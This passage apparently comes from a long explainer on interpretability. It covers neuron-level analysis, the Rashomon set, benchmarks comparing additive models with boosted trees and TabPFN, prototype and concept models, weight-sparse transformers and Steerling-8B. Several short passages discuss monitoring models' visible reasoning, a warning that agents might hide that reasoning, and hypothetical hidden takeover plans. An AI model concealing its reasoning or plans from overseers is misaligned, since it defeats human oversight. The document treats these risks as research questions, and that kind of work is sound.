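On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its "experts" (blocks of neurons) for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, which raised the model's next-token prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what activated each neuron and what its output affected, and sorted these connections into groups. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

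They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions on other tasks. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is far more informative than someone's opinion that a neuron makes sense, but 95% accuracy is less impressive when few passages activate the neuron. Suppose one passage in a hundred activates it strongly, and the model is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 495 that don't, so about five out of six of its picks would be wrong.

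In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired, so the descriptions capture much of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active.

All five researchers work for Goodfire, but others have found related results. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. If this holds up, researchers could skip the stand-in network and trace the Dallas question through the model's own neurons.

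Larger models may not be easier to follow, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Even the 7.8% in Goodfire's test means 320 neurons in every layer, which would be 12,800 for a single token in a model with 40 layers.

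### Why labels don't predict behaviour

Suppose researchers had labelled all 2,000 neurons in the bank's network, and one in the first layer responds to applicants who have held the same job for at least five years. Ana couldn't tell from the label whether the neuron raised or lowered her predicted risk. The neuron affects the output through 1,000 neurons in the second layer, and which of those are active depends on everything else in her file, so it could lower her predicted risk and raise another applicant's.

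Nanda makes a similar point about dangerous plans. He asked readers of the Hindustan Times to imagine a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless by itself but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so checking them all at one pair a second would take nearly 1,500 years, and a plan would probably involve more than two neurons. Researchers can narrow the search by looking only at neurons that are connected and active together, but they still can't be sure they have found every combination that matters.

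Averages can also hide rare behaviour. Dropping 92.2% of the activations raised the loss by 2.9% overall, which could be a small rise on every token, or almost no rise on 99% of tokens and a very large one on the rest. The difference hardly matters for ordinary text, but the weak activations could be the important ones for someone looking for a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations.

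Researchers also base their descriptions on the texts they have. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to both Goodfire publications that people took up this research largely because models do unexpected things in new situations. A neuron whose label fits every text in a collection may do something else on a prompt unlike any of them. To predict what a model will do with inputs they haven't seen, as anyone can with the points table, researchers would need to understand its computation.

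### Reading what the model writes

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has given developers an easier way to follow them. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, another of Scott Alexander's posts, explains that companies adopted this method because it made models better at hard problems, and that the safety benefit was a coincidence. A network has a fixed number of layers, so on a long problem it writes down an intermediate result and runs again with that text as input. People or other models can read the text and look for signs of a harmful plan. They would lose this check if developers fed the network's internal numbers back into its first layer instead of text, because nobody can yet read those numbers reliably.

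The text can also be misleading even when people can read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*. Harmless-looking text is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no harmful plan, though a harmful plan that does appear in the text is still a useful warning.

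## Accuracy on tables of data

Ana's bank would have little reason to study how its network works if a readable model made just as few mistakes. Rudin thinks such a model usually exists for tabular data, while Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. The evidence so far supports a position between the two. A good additive model often matches black boxes on tabular data, but on average it is slightly less accurate than the best ones, and the newest black boxes have widened the gap.

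### The Rashomon set

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr build on it in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), where they study the *Rashomon set*:

> Rashomon set = all models f in F for which error(f) ≤ error(f*) + θ

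F is a family of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. f* is the model in F with the lowest error on the training data, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree in F that misclassifies at most 21% of them.

Rudin argues against Breiman using the same effect that he used against other statisticians. If there are many good models, she says, some of them are likely to be interpretable.

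The argument also depends on simple models being able to closely imitate complicated ones, since a thousand good models could all be complicated. Suppose the bank's best model has a wiggly curve for debts and misjudges 20% of applicants. An engineer replaces the curve with five steps, like the lines of a points table, and this changes the decision for 0.8% of applicants. Each changed decision adds at most one mistake, so the new model misjudges at most 20.8% of applicants and is still in the set.

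Semenova and colleagues make the same argument for whole families of models. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance δ of it. Every "ball", meaning all the models within δ of a given model, therefore contains at least one simple model. If several separate balls fit inside the Rashomon set, the set must contain at least that many simple and accurate models.

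Rudin suspects that Breiman missed such models because he was thinking only of linear models and greedily built trees. Unlike a linear model, an additive model can fit a risk that falls with age and then levels off. For some datasets, today's programs can list every accurate small tree.

### Why noise helps simple models

Semenova and colleagues later asked why so many real datasets have large Rashomon sets. Their answer, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), is that the outcomes are partly random. Two borrowers with identical files may turn out differently because one of them falls ill. The argument has four steps:

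1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to the next.
2. A complicated model can therefore fit accidents of the training sample, and it does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler family of models.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models are about as good as the best one, because bad models become rarer much faster than good ones as the family shrinks. The analyst may then find an even simpler model that does as well.

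Noise also shrinks the measured difference between two models. Suppose one model would be wrong about 5% of applicants and another about 7% if outcomes were perfectly predictable, and that chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The first model is now wrong when it had the right answer and chance reversed it (0.95 × 0.2 = 19%), or when it had the wrong answer and chance didn't (0.05 × 0.8 = 4%), which makes 23%. The same calculation gives 24.2% for the second. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2. In general, if chance reverses a share r of the outcomes:

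> measured error = r + (1 − 2r) × error without noise

So every gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r, and at r = 50% it vanishes.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If the better model is right about every applicant the worse one gets right, and the bank tests both on 200 applicants, the two would tie in only about one test in 50 without noise. With noise, the worse model would tie or win in about one test in six.

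Whether the better model has really lost part of its advantage depends on where the noise comes from. If borrowers default because of bad luck, the bank gains only 1.2 points by using the better model, because the bad luck changes the actual outcomes. But if the 20% are typing mistakes in the records, the better model still predicts correctly for 2% more borrowers, although the bank can't see this in its records.

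### Where the argument fails

The calculation assumes that chance reverses outcomes equally often for everyone. If chance reverses only outcomes that both models would have predicted correctly, both error rates rise equally and the gap stays at 2 points.

More data also weakens the argument. A complicated model that fits chance patterns in 1,000 loans may find real patterns in a million, because the chance variations average out. The analyst in step 3 would then have no reason to switch.

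The assumption that a simple model can imitate a complicated one can also fail. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions the case of noiseless labels that come from a complicated function. For example, suppose each of ten boxes is ticked at random, and the label is "yes" whenever the number of ticks is odd. No single box or pair of boxes gives any information about the label, so an additive model would do far worse than a program that counts the ticks. Adding noise would narrow the gap but would not make the additive model good.

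Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate noiseless problems such as language and image recognition, where a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, and she doesn't claim that simple models suffice for them. But she writes that neural networks have made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Researchers can test this claim, and most of the data in the comparisons below come from real applications with some noise.

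### Comparisons that find little or no loss

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. The study used 68,500 runs to search for good settings for each method and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This rules out the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate, though they could still be slightly more accurate on average.

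Mostly the same researchers had published an earlier comparison, Zschech et al. (2022), on 12 datasets. Here are the best results for additive models and black boxes on six of them:

| Prediction | Measure | Best additive model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay? (FICO) | F1, higher is better | 0.728 | 0.722 |
| Will a phone customer leave? | F1, higher is better | 0.800 | 0.790 |
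| Is an airline passenger satisfied? | F1, higher is better | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| Violent crimes in an area | RMSE, lower is better | 0.311 | 0.319 |
| Value of a house | RMSE, lower is better | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| Bikes hired per hour | RMSE, lower is better | 0.060 | 0.041 |

F1 is a score out of 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. RMSE is a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors. Zschech et al. call the differences "marginally small", which is fair for yes-or-no questions. The FICO scores varied by about 0.009 from one test to another, so the additive model's lead there is not meaningful.

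The bike result is different because the gap, though only 0.019, is a third of the additive model's error, and the results hardly varied between tests. The additive model's weakness here roughly fits the noise argument, since hired bikes can be counted exactly and demand probably depends on combinations of hour, weekday and weather that a few pairwise terms can't fully describe.

The additive model that scored 0.951 for airline passengers isn't very readable either. Each of its curves describes a mixture of several inputs, and Zschech et al. found such plots hard to interpret when there were many inputs. The *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), an additive model in which each curve covers a single input, is more readable and scored 0.945. It was the most accurate interpretable model on half of the 12 datasets.

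Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected published results from 143 papers on 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. The neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, as one would expect if more data weakens the noise argument, but their advantage had narrowed over time.

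When a paper reported several versions of a method, Doohan and colleagues recorded the best one, which favors whichever method the paper's researchers tried in more versions. Most of the networks also had a plain, older design. On tables, the strongest alternatives to additive models have usually been *boosted trees*, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

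### Not all readable models are equally good

Someone who picks a poor interpretable model will overestimate how much accuracy they lose by avoiding black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, using more than 700,000 training runs. It shows how much the choice of interpretable model matters, but it includes no black boxes, so it can't measure the accuracy lost by avoiding them.

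EBMs ranked first at predicting quantities, closely followed by *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short mathematical formula. Linear models ranked near the bottom. Nearest-neighbour models had very uneven results and did badly when there were many inputs but few examples, so a bank that wants to show Ana her three most similar borrowers may lose more accuracy than one that shows her an EBM's curves.

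For yes-or-no questions, EBMs had a small lead and most of the other methods overlapped. The researchers couldn't predict the best method from features of the dataset, such as its size and how well the classes separate, and they recommend trying several.

Their results also raise a doubt about Rudin's diagnosis of decision trees. She blames the mediocre accuracy of traditional trees on greedy construction. In this comparison, trees from a program that searches for the provably best small tree were much smaller than greedy ones but, if anything, slightly less accurate, and they took about a hundred times as long to train. The search therefore bought readability and not accuracy. (The researchers did limit each final training run to 300 seconds and greedy trees to six levels, so neither method was completely free.)

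Even among interpretable models, there may be a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Researchers working with traffic data scored each model's interpretability by combining its number of parameters with people's rankings of model types. Among the interpretable models, higher scorers predicted less accurately, while the black boxes showed no such pattern. An EBM with 99 inputs has 99 curves plus its pairwise grids, so the accuracy of EBMs isn't evidence that a much simpler model, such as a five-line points table, would also be accurate.

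### Boosted trees pull ahead

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and data with errors that would let a model see the answer. They then trained about 25 million models.

They rank methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. Each dataset counts as a series of matches between methods, and the method with the lower error wins:

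> chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. These were some of the ratings in 2025:

| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (additive model) | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

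"Tuned" means the researchers tried up to 200 further settings and kept the best. "Combined" means they averaged the predictions of models with different settings.

With default settings, EBM and LightGBM perform equally well. After tuning, LightGBM leads by 214 points, which means it would win on about 77% of datasets. The tuned EBM had a slight advantage under the rules, because its training sometimes ran past the one-hour limit and the researchers didn't repeat those runs.

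Differences in tuning probably explain part of the disagreement between studies. Zschech et al. used default or recommended settings, which suit additive models because their fixed form leaves less to tune. But additive models can still lose at default settings. CatBoost led EBM by 230 points when both used defaults, so a researcher could report a tie or a clear defeat for EBM depending on which implementation of boosted trees they chose.

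### By how much?

Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. A method that beat the others by a thousandth on every dataset would get a very high rating.

Erickson and colleagues therefore also report how much lower the best method's error is than other methods', averaged over the datasets. For the tuned and combined versions, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For yes-or-no questions, the error is one minus the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, which here is the chance of placing a defaulter above a borrower who repaid. If EBM scores 0.80 on a typical dataset, its error is 0.20, and these percentages would imply scores of about 0.81 for LightGBM and 0.83 for the best method.

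That conversion is rough, because the averages also include datasets with more than two classes or with quantities to predict. The "best method" also differs between datasets, and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Still, the conversion suggests that a bank that chose an EBM over LightGBM would typically lose around one point on this measure.

### Pretrained networks

A new kind of black box has since widened the gap. TabPFN is a neural network whose developers train it in advance on artificial tables, about 100 million of them for its second version. A bank gives the network all its past loans together with Ana's file, and the network outputs a prediction in one pass, without further training. According to *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, a post by the blogger mindfulmodeler, the first TabPFN, in 2022, was clunky and suited only to small data, and the second, in 2025,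 made such networks serious contenders.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena's ratings as of 10 June 2026. TabPFN-3 had 1673 with default settings, LightGBM 1433 and EBM 1272, the latter two tuned and combined. The gap between TabPFN-3 and EBM is therefore 401 points, or about ten wins for every loss. Plain linear models were at 962. (Ratings depend on which other methods are in the ranking, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.)

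Two of TabArena's founders helped to create the second version of TabPFN, and one of them is affiliated with the company that develops it, as their paper discloses. But the benchmark's code and results are public, and other tests have produced similar results. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, reports that the latest pretrained networks won about 83% of the time on 189 classification tasks assembled by another company, Neuralk-AI.

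The commercial site AIMultiple reports scores on the same measure, the chance of ranking two cases correctly. On small tables of numbers, the best pretrained network averaged 93.7% and logistic regression, one of the simplest models, averaged 91.2%. On small tables that mixed numbers with categories, logistic regression fell to 77.5%. On large tables of numbers, the newest TabPFN (version 3.5) and two rivals averaged 99.6%, compared with 97.0% for a popular kind of boosted trees.

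These results are evidence against Rudin's claim that neural networks can't make a dent in noisy problems. Neural networks now win most comparisons on tables, many of which record things people do, such as repaying loans or changing phone companies. The results are weaker evidence against her more modest claim that readable models perform *similarly*, because that depends on the margin θ. If the margin is one point and the best boosted trees are wrong about 20% of applicants, an additive model that is wrong about 20.8% is within it. If a pretrained network then lowers the best error to 19%, the additive model is outside the margin, even though its own error hasn't changed.

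Like the nearest-neighbour model, TabPFN uses the past loans afresh each time it makes a prediction. The bank can therefore delete Boris's record, run the model again without retraining it and see exactly how Ana's prediction changes, although this doesn't explain why his record affected it.

### Datasets, tuning and metrics

TabArena covers only tables with 500 to 250,000 training examples, and only problems where a random split into training and test data makes sense. Cox's point about changed conditions applies here too. A one-point lead on a random split might grow, vanish or reverse if interest rates and applicants change next year, and we can't tell which from TabArena's current datasets.

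Researchers can also unintentionally tune one side more than the other. The inventors of IGANN, an additive model based on neural networks, reported that it could beat EBMs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs often did better than IGANN, and attributed the earlier result to the inventors' settings, which allowed EBMs no pairwise terms.

The choice of metric matters most when a model is used for more than yes-or-no decisions. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of TabArena's datasets have two classes, 8 have more, and 13 have a quantity to predict, and TabArena uses a different measure for each type. Suppose one model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 5% and another puts it at 15%. Both estimates are below the bank's limit of 20%, so the bank would approve her with either model, and a test that counts wrong decisions would give both the same score. But on a loan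 of 10,000 euros with nothing recovered after a default, the expected loss is 500 euros under the first estimate and 1,500 under the second, so a bank that sets interest rates by risk needs to know which is right.

The same gap can also look large or small depending on whether you measure it in percentage points or as a reduction in errors. AIMultiple's 97.0% and 99.6% are only 2.6 points apart, but the share of pairs in the wrong order falls by 87%, from 3.0% to 0.4%. On medium-sized mixed tables, its figures are 83.4% for the best older method and 85.5% for the best pretrained network, which is nearly the same gap in points but a reduction of only 13%.

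### When one point matters

For a bank that decides 50,000 applications a year, one percentage point of error means 500 wrong decisions. If a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros on average, that is a million euros a year, and the bank will want a good reason to use the less accurate model. In a hospital, some of those 500 wrong decisions could lead to deaths, which is why London objects to preferring simple models by default. For a landlord with 50 applicants a year, one percentage point means one wrong decision every two years.

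A bank should first check that a one-point lead in accuracy is real. If two models disagree about 10% of applicants and the bank tests them on 1,000, chance typically shifts the difference between their error rates by about one percentage point either way, so a vendor's one-point lead on a test of that size is weak evidence that its model is better. With 10,000 test cases, the typical shift falls to about 0.3 points.

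Even if the network's one-point lead is real, the bank may gain more from being able to read the model. For example, staff might spot a wrong entry in a file because the points table gives a strange result, when they would have missed it with the network. If this corrects one in every hundred of the bank's decisions, the readable model makes up the whole point. The bank should probably use the network if it corrects only one in a thousand.

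## Accuracy on images and language

An additive model can show the effect of debt as a curve because a debt of 60% of income means much the same for every applicant. Nobody could learn anything from a similar curve for the redness of one pixel, because a pixel has no such fixed meaning. A colour photograph of a cat measuring 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nearly all of them change if the photographer moves the camera slightly, although the picture still shows the same cat.

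Words mean more by themselves than pixels do, but they also change one another's meaning. To recognise favourable film reviews, a model has to let "not" lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad", but an additive model gives "not" the same effect everywhere. A pairwise term would solve this case, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, and many meanings depend on more than two words.

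An interpretable model of images or text has to learn meaningful parts first, such as a beak or a legal topic, and then combine them in a way a person can follow. Researchers usually let a neural network learn the parts, so a person can follow only how the model combines them.

### Matching parts of a picture

A *prototype network* compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced a well-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It identifies a bird in four steps:

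1. A neural network divides the photograph into a grid and summarises each cell as a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every cell with its stored prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is a patch of a real training photograph, such as the head of one particular woodpecker.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

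A prototype network classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. If the bird's head matches a woodpecker's head with a similarity of 4, and that prototype has a weight of 1.2, the match adds 4.8 points to the score for that woodpecker species. The user can look at both heads and judge whether they are alike. On photographs of 200 bird species, prototype networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

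As with kNN-LM, though, the neural network determines what counts as similar. The user can see that the model matched two patches, but not whether it matched them by their colour, their shape or the branch behind them.

In 2025 Donnelly and colleagues applied the Rashomon set to these models in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. They kept the prototypes fixed and looked for many sets of final weights that were about equally accurate. A user who notices that a prototype shows only the background can then switch to a model that ignores it, without retraining the network. So at least some of the equally good models that Rudin expects for tabular data also exist for images, though these all share one opaque first stage.

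### Breast-cancer risk from mammograms

Mirai, a neural network from MIT, uses a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) to predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next five years. Rudin's group kept Mirai's first layers, which turn the image into lists of numbers, and replaced the rest with a simple comparison of matching areas in the two breasts. The resulting model, AsymMirai, bases its risk estimate on the place where the breasts differ most. A radiologist can look at that place and decide whether the difference matters.

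Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on about 210,000 mammograms from 82,000 patients and published the results in the journal *Radiology* in 2024. They used the same ranking measure as the pneumonia study, on which random guessing scores 0.5. In predicting cancer within one year, Mirai scored 0.84 and AsymMirai 0.79. For cancer within five years, the scores were 0.71 and 0.66.

A gap of 0.05 means AsymMirai puts about five more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. That is larger than most of the gaps between additive models and black boxes on tabular data. Radiologists might make up some of the difference by rejecting asymmetries caused by, for example, the patient's position, but this test didn't measure how well they do with AsymMirai's help. It did show that a simple comparison of the left and right breasts is enough to get most of Mirai's performance, which nobody could have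 learned from Mirai itself.

### Concept models and leakage

A *concept model* uses parts that people name in advance, whereas a prototype network takes its parts from the training pictures. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the two-stage version that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A neural network first scores each named concept, and a second function, often a weighted sum, turns these scores into a prediction. Training penalises both wrong concept scores and wrong predictions, so someone has to label the training data with concepts as well as answers.

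For a chest X-ray, the network might output 0.9 for "cloudy patch" and 0.2 for "fluid around the lung", and the second stage would calculate the risk of pneumonia from these two numbers. A doctor who sees no cloudy patch could change the 0.9 to zero and get a corrected prediction.

But a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called *concept leakage*. Suppose the network tends to give obvious cloudy patches 0.90 on images from one hospital and 0.95 on images from another. A doctor would read both scores as "yes". The second stage could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, especially if many other concepts had similar small differences. It could then predict a higher risk for patients at the hospital with more pneumonia, while the explanation would still list only cloudy patches and fluid.

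Rounding every score to zero or one would remove most of this hidden information, but it would also remove legitimate uncertainty about faint patches, which might make the model less accurate. Leakage therefore makes it harder to measure how much accuracy concept models lose, because a concept model that matches a black box may do so partly by using information beyond its named concepts.

### A language model made mostly of zeros

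The models described so far have a readable second stage on top of an opaque network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the whole network instead. A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Besides ordinary neurons, a transformer has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

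After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They started with an ordinary network and removed more and more weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. If Ana's bank did this to the million weights between its two layers, each neuron in the second layer would keep about one connection on average. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

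The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. To find the circuit for a task, a program removed as many parts of the network as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It removed each part by fixing that part's activation at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

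One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

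Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it lies inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore cause an error, and it did, even in the complete network. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, because they hadn't yet tried those inputs.

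Explaining one circuit in detail took a researcher about a day, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Much of the problem is hardware, since AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the numbers are zeros in irregular places. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method guarantees clean connections but "comes at a terrible cost".

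Removing more weights from a model of fixed size also makes it less capable. But when the researchers made the network larger and kept the number of remaining weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. So the amount of capability lost for a given gain in interpretability isn't fixed, though so far the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights.

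Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. They suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would avoid the cost of building a whole sparse model at the frontier.

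### Small circuits can mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits also looked understandable, but Drori found several signs that they weren't always faithful.

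In one test, he asked for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this pattern, which makes no sense in English. The program still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, which uses "he" and "she", needed about ten parts. By choosing which parts to remove, the program had partly created the behaviour it was supposed to find.

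Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the examples used to find the circuit, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have mainly used the first method. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and it often found a circuit that used the second method.

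These results cast doubt on the search for circuits, not on sparse training. Gao and colleagues had partly guarded against the problem by checking that the full model failed when they removed a circuit, and their bracket prediction also held for the full model. Evidence about single weights doesn't depend on that search. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

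### How Steerling-8B combines its concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, kept an ordinary, dense network and put a concept model at the end of it. The resulting language model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, according to the company's February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). Steerling-8B learns its concepts during training, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for features in a model after it has been trained.

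At each position in a text, the network computes a list of numbers, h, which an ordinary language model would use directly to choose a token. Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

> h = k + u + ε
>
> score of a token = k·w + u·w + ε·w

Here k is a sum over about 33,000 *known* concepts, which have names. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, which is multiplied by how active the concept is at that position. The term u is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 *unknown* concepts, which the model learns and which have no names in advance. The *residual*, ε, is the rest of h. The list w holds the output weights for one possible token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A token with a higher score is more likely to appear.

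The contributions of the parts simply add up, as in an additive model. Here is an invented example for the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas:

| Part | Activation | Points for "Austin" | Points for "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| "Capital cities" | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Unknown concept 5,012 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Residual | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 3.5 |

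A lead of 2.5 points makes "Austin" about 12 times as likely as "Houston" (e^2.5). Without the concept for capital cities, the totals would be 4.4 and 4.3, so the choice between the two depends mainly on this concept. But the table doesn't show why "Texas" has an activation of 0.9. The billions of weights below the concepts determine that, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

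### Where the names come from

A concept model needs labelled data, and nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand. Madsen and colleagues therefore had a language model write tags for 44 million short passages. They grouped 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller network to assign these concepts to about 11 billion passages.

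People also checked the names. For each of 100 concepts, volunteers or staff saw only the words most typical of the passages labelled with it. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, raters scored the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text, though it doesn't show that the corresponding parts of Steerling-8B represent the same things.

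In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) train the model to predict the missing text, activate the right known concepts, keep known and unknown concepts from duplicating each other, and use the unknown concepts for whatever the known ones leave out. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model satisfies it by activating the concept at any one token. If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the model's estimated probability that the concept appears in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%.

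Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a special mask, working on a block of text at a time. Guide Labs chose this method partly for interpretability. One can measure how much a word in the question matters by hiding it and seeing how the answer's score changes. An ordinary language model may respond strangely to hidden words because, unlike Steerling-8B, it was not trained on them.

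### What the concepts cost in accuracy

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average over seven benchmarks. Those two models date from 2023 or early 2024, are similar in size to Steerling-8B, and used more computing. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of a wider group of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

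These comparisons can't separate the effect of the concepts from differences in data and training. Ismail and colleagues made a better comparison by training the same networks with and without concepts, in three sizes. The two versions' scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same, especially for the larger sizes. In the later paper, which covers a thousandfold range of computing, the concepts again reduced accuracy slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. If this is right, this kind of interpretability reduces accuracy far less than removing 999 of every 1,000 weights does. But all these results come from the company that sells the approach.

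An outside test was less favourable. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical cases to Steerling-8B and to Qwen 2.5 7B, a black box of similar size from Alibaba. Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%) of the 144 cases that doctors had judged hazardous, and Qwen detected 65 (45%). Steerling-8B also raised false alarms on about 30% of the harmless cases, compared with 16% for Qwen. However, Qwen had received extra training to follow instructions, and the version of Steerling-8B that Guide Labs released in February had not, so some of the difference is probably due to that training rather than to the concepts.

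### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also claim that their models become easier to understand as they grow. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly and relied less on the residual. The words that a concept made more likely also matched its name better.

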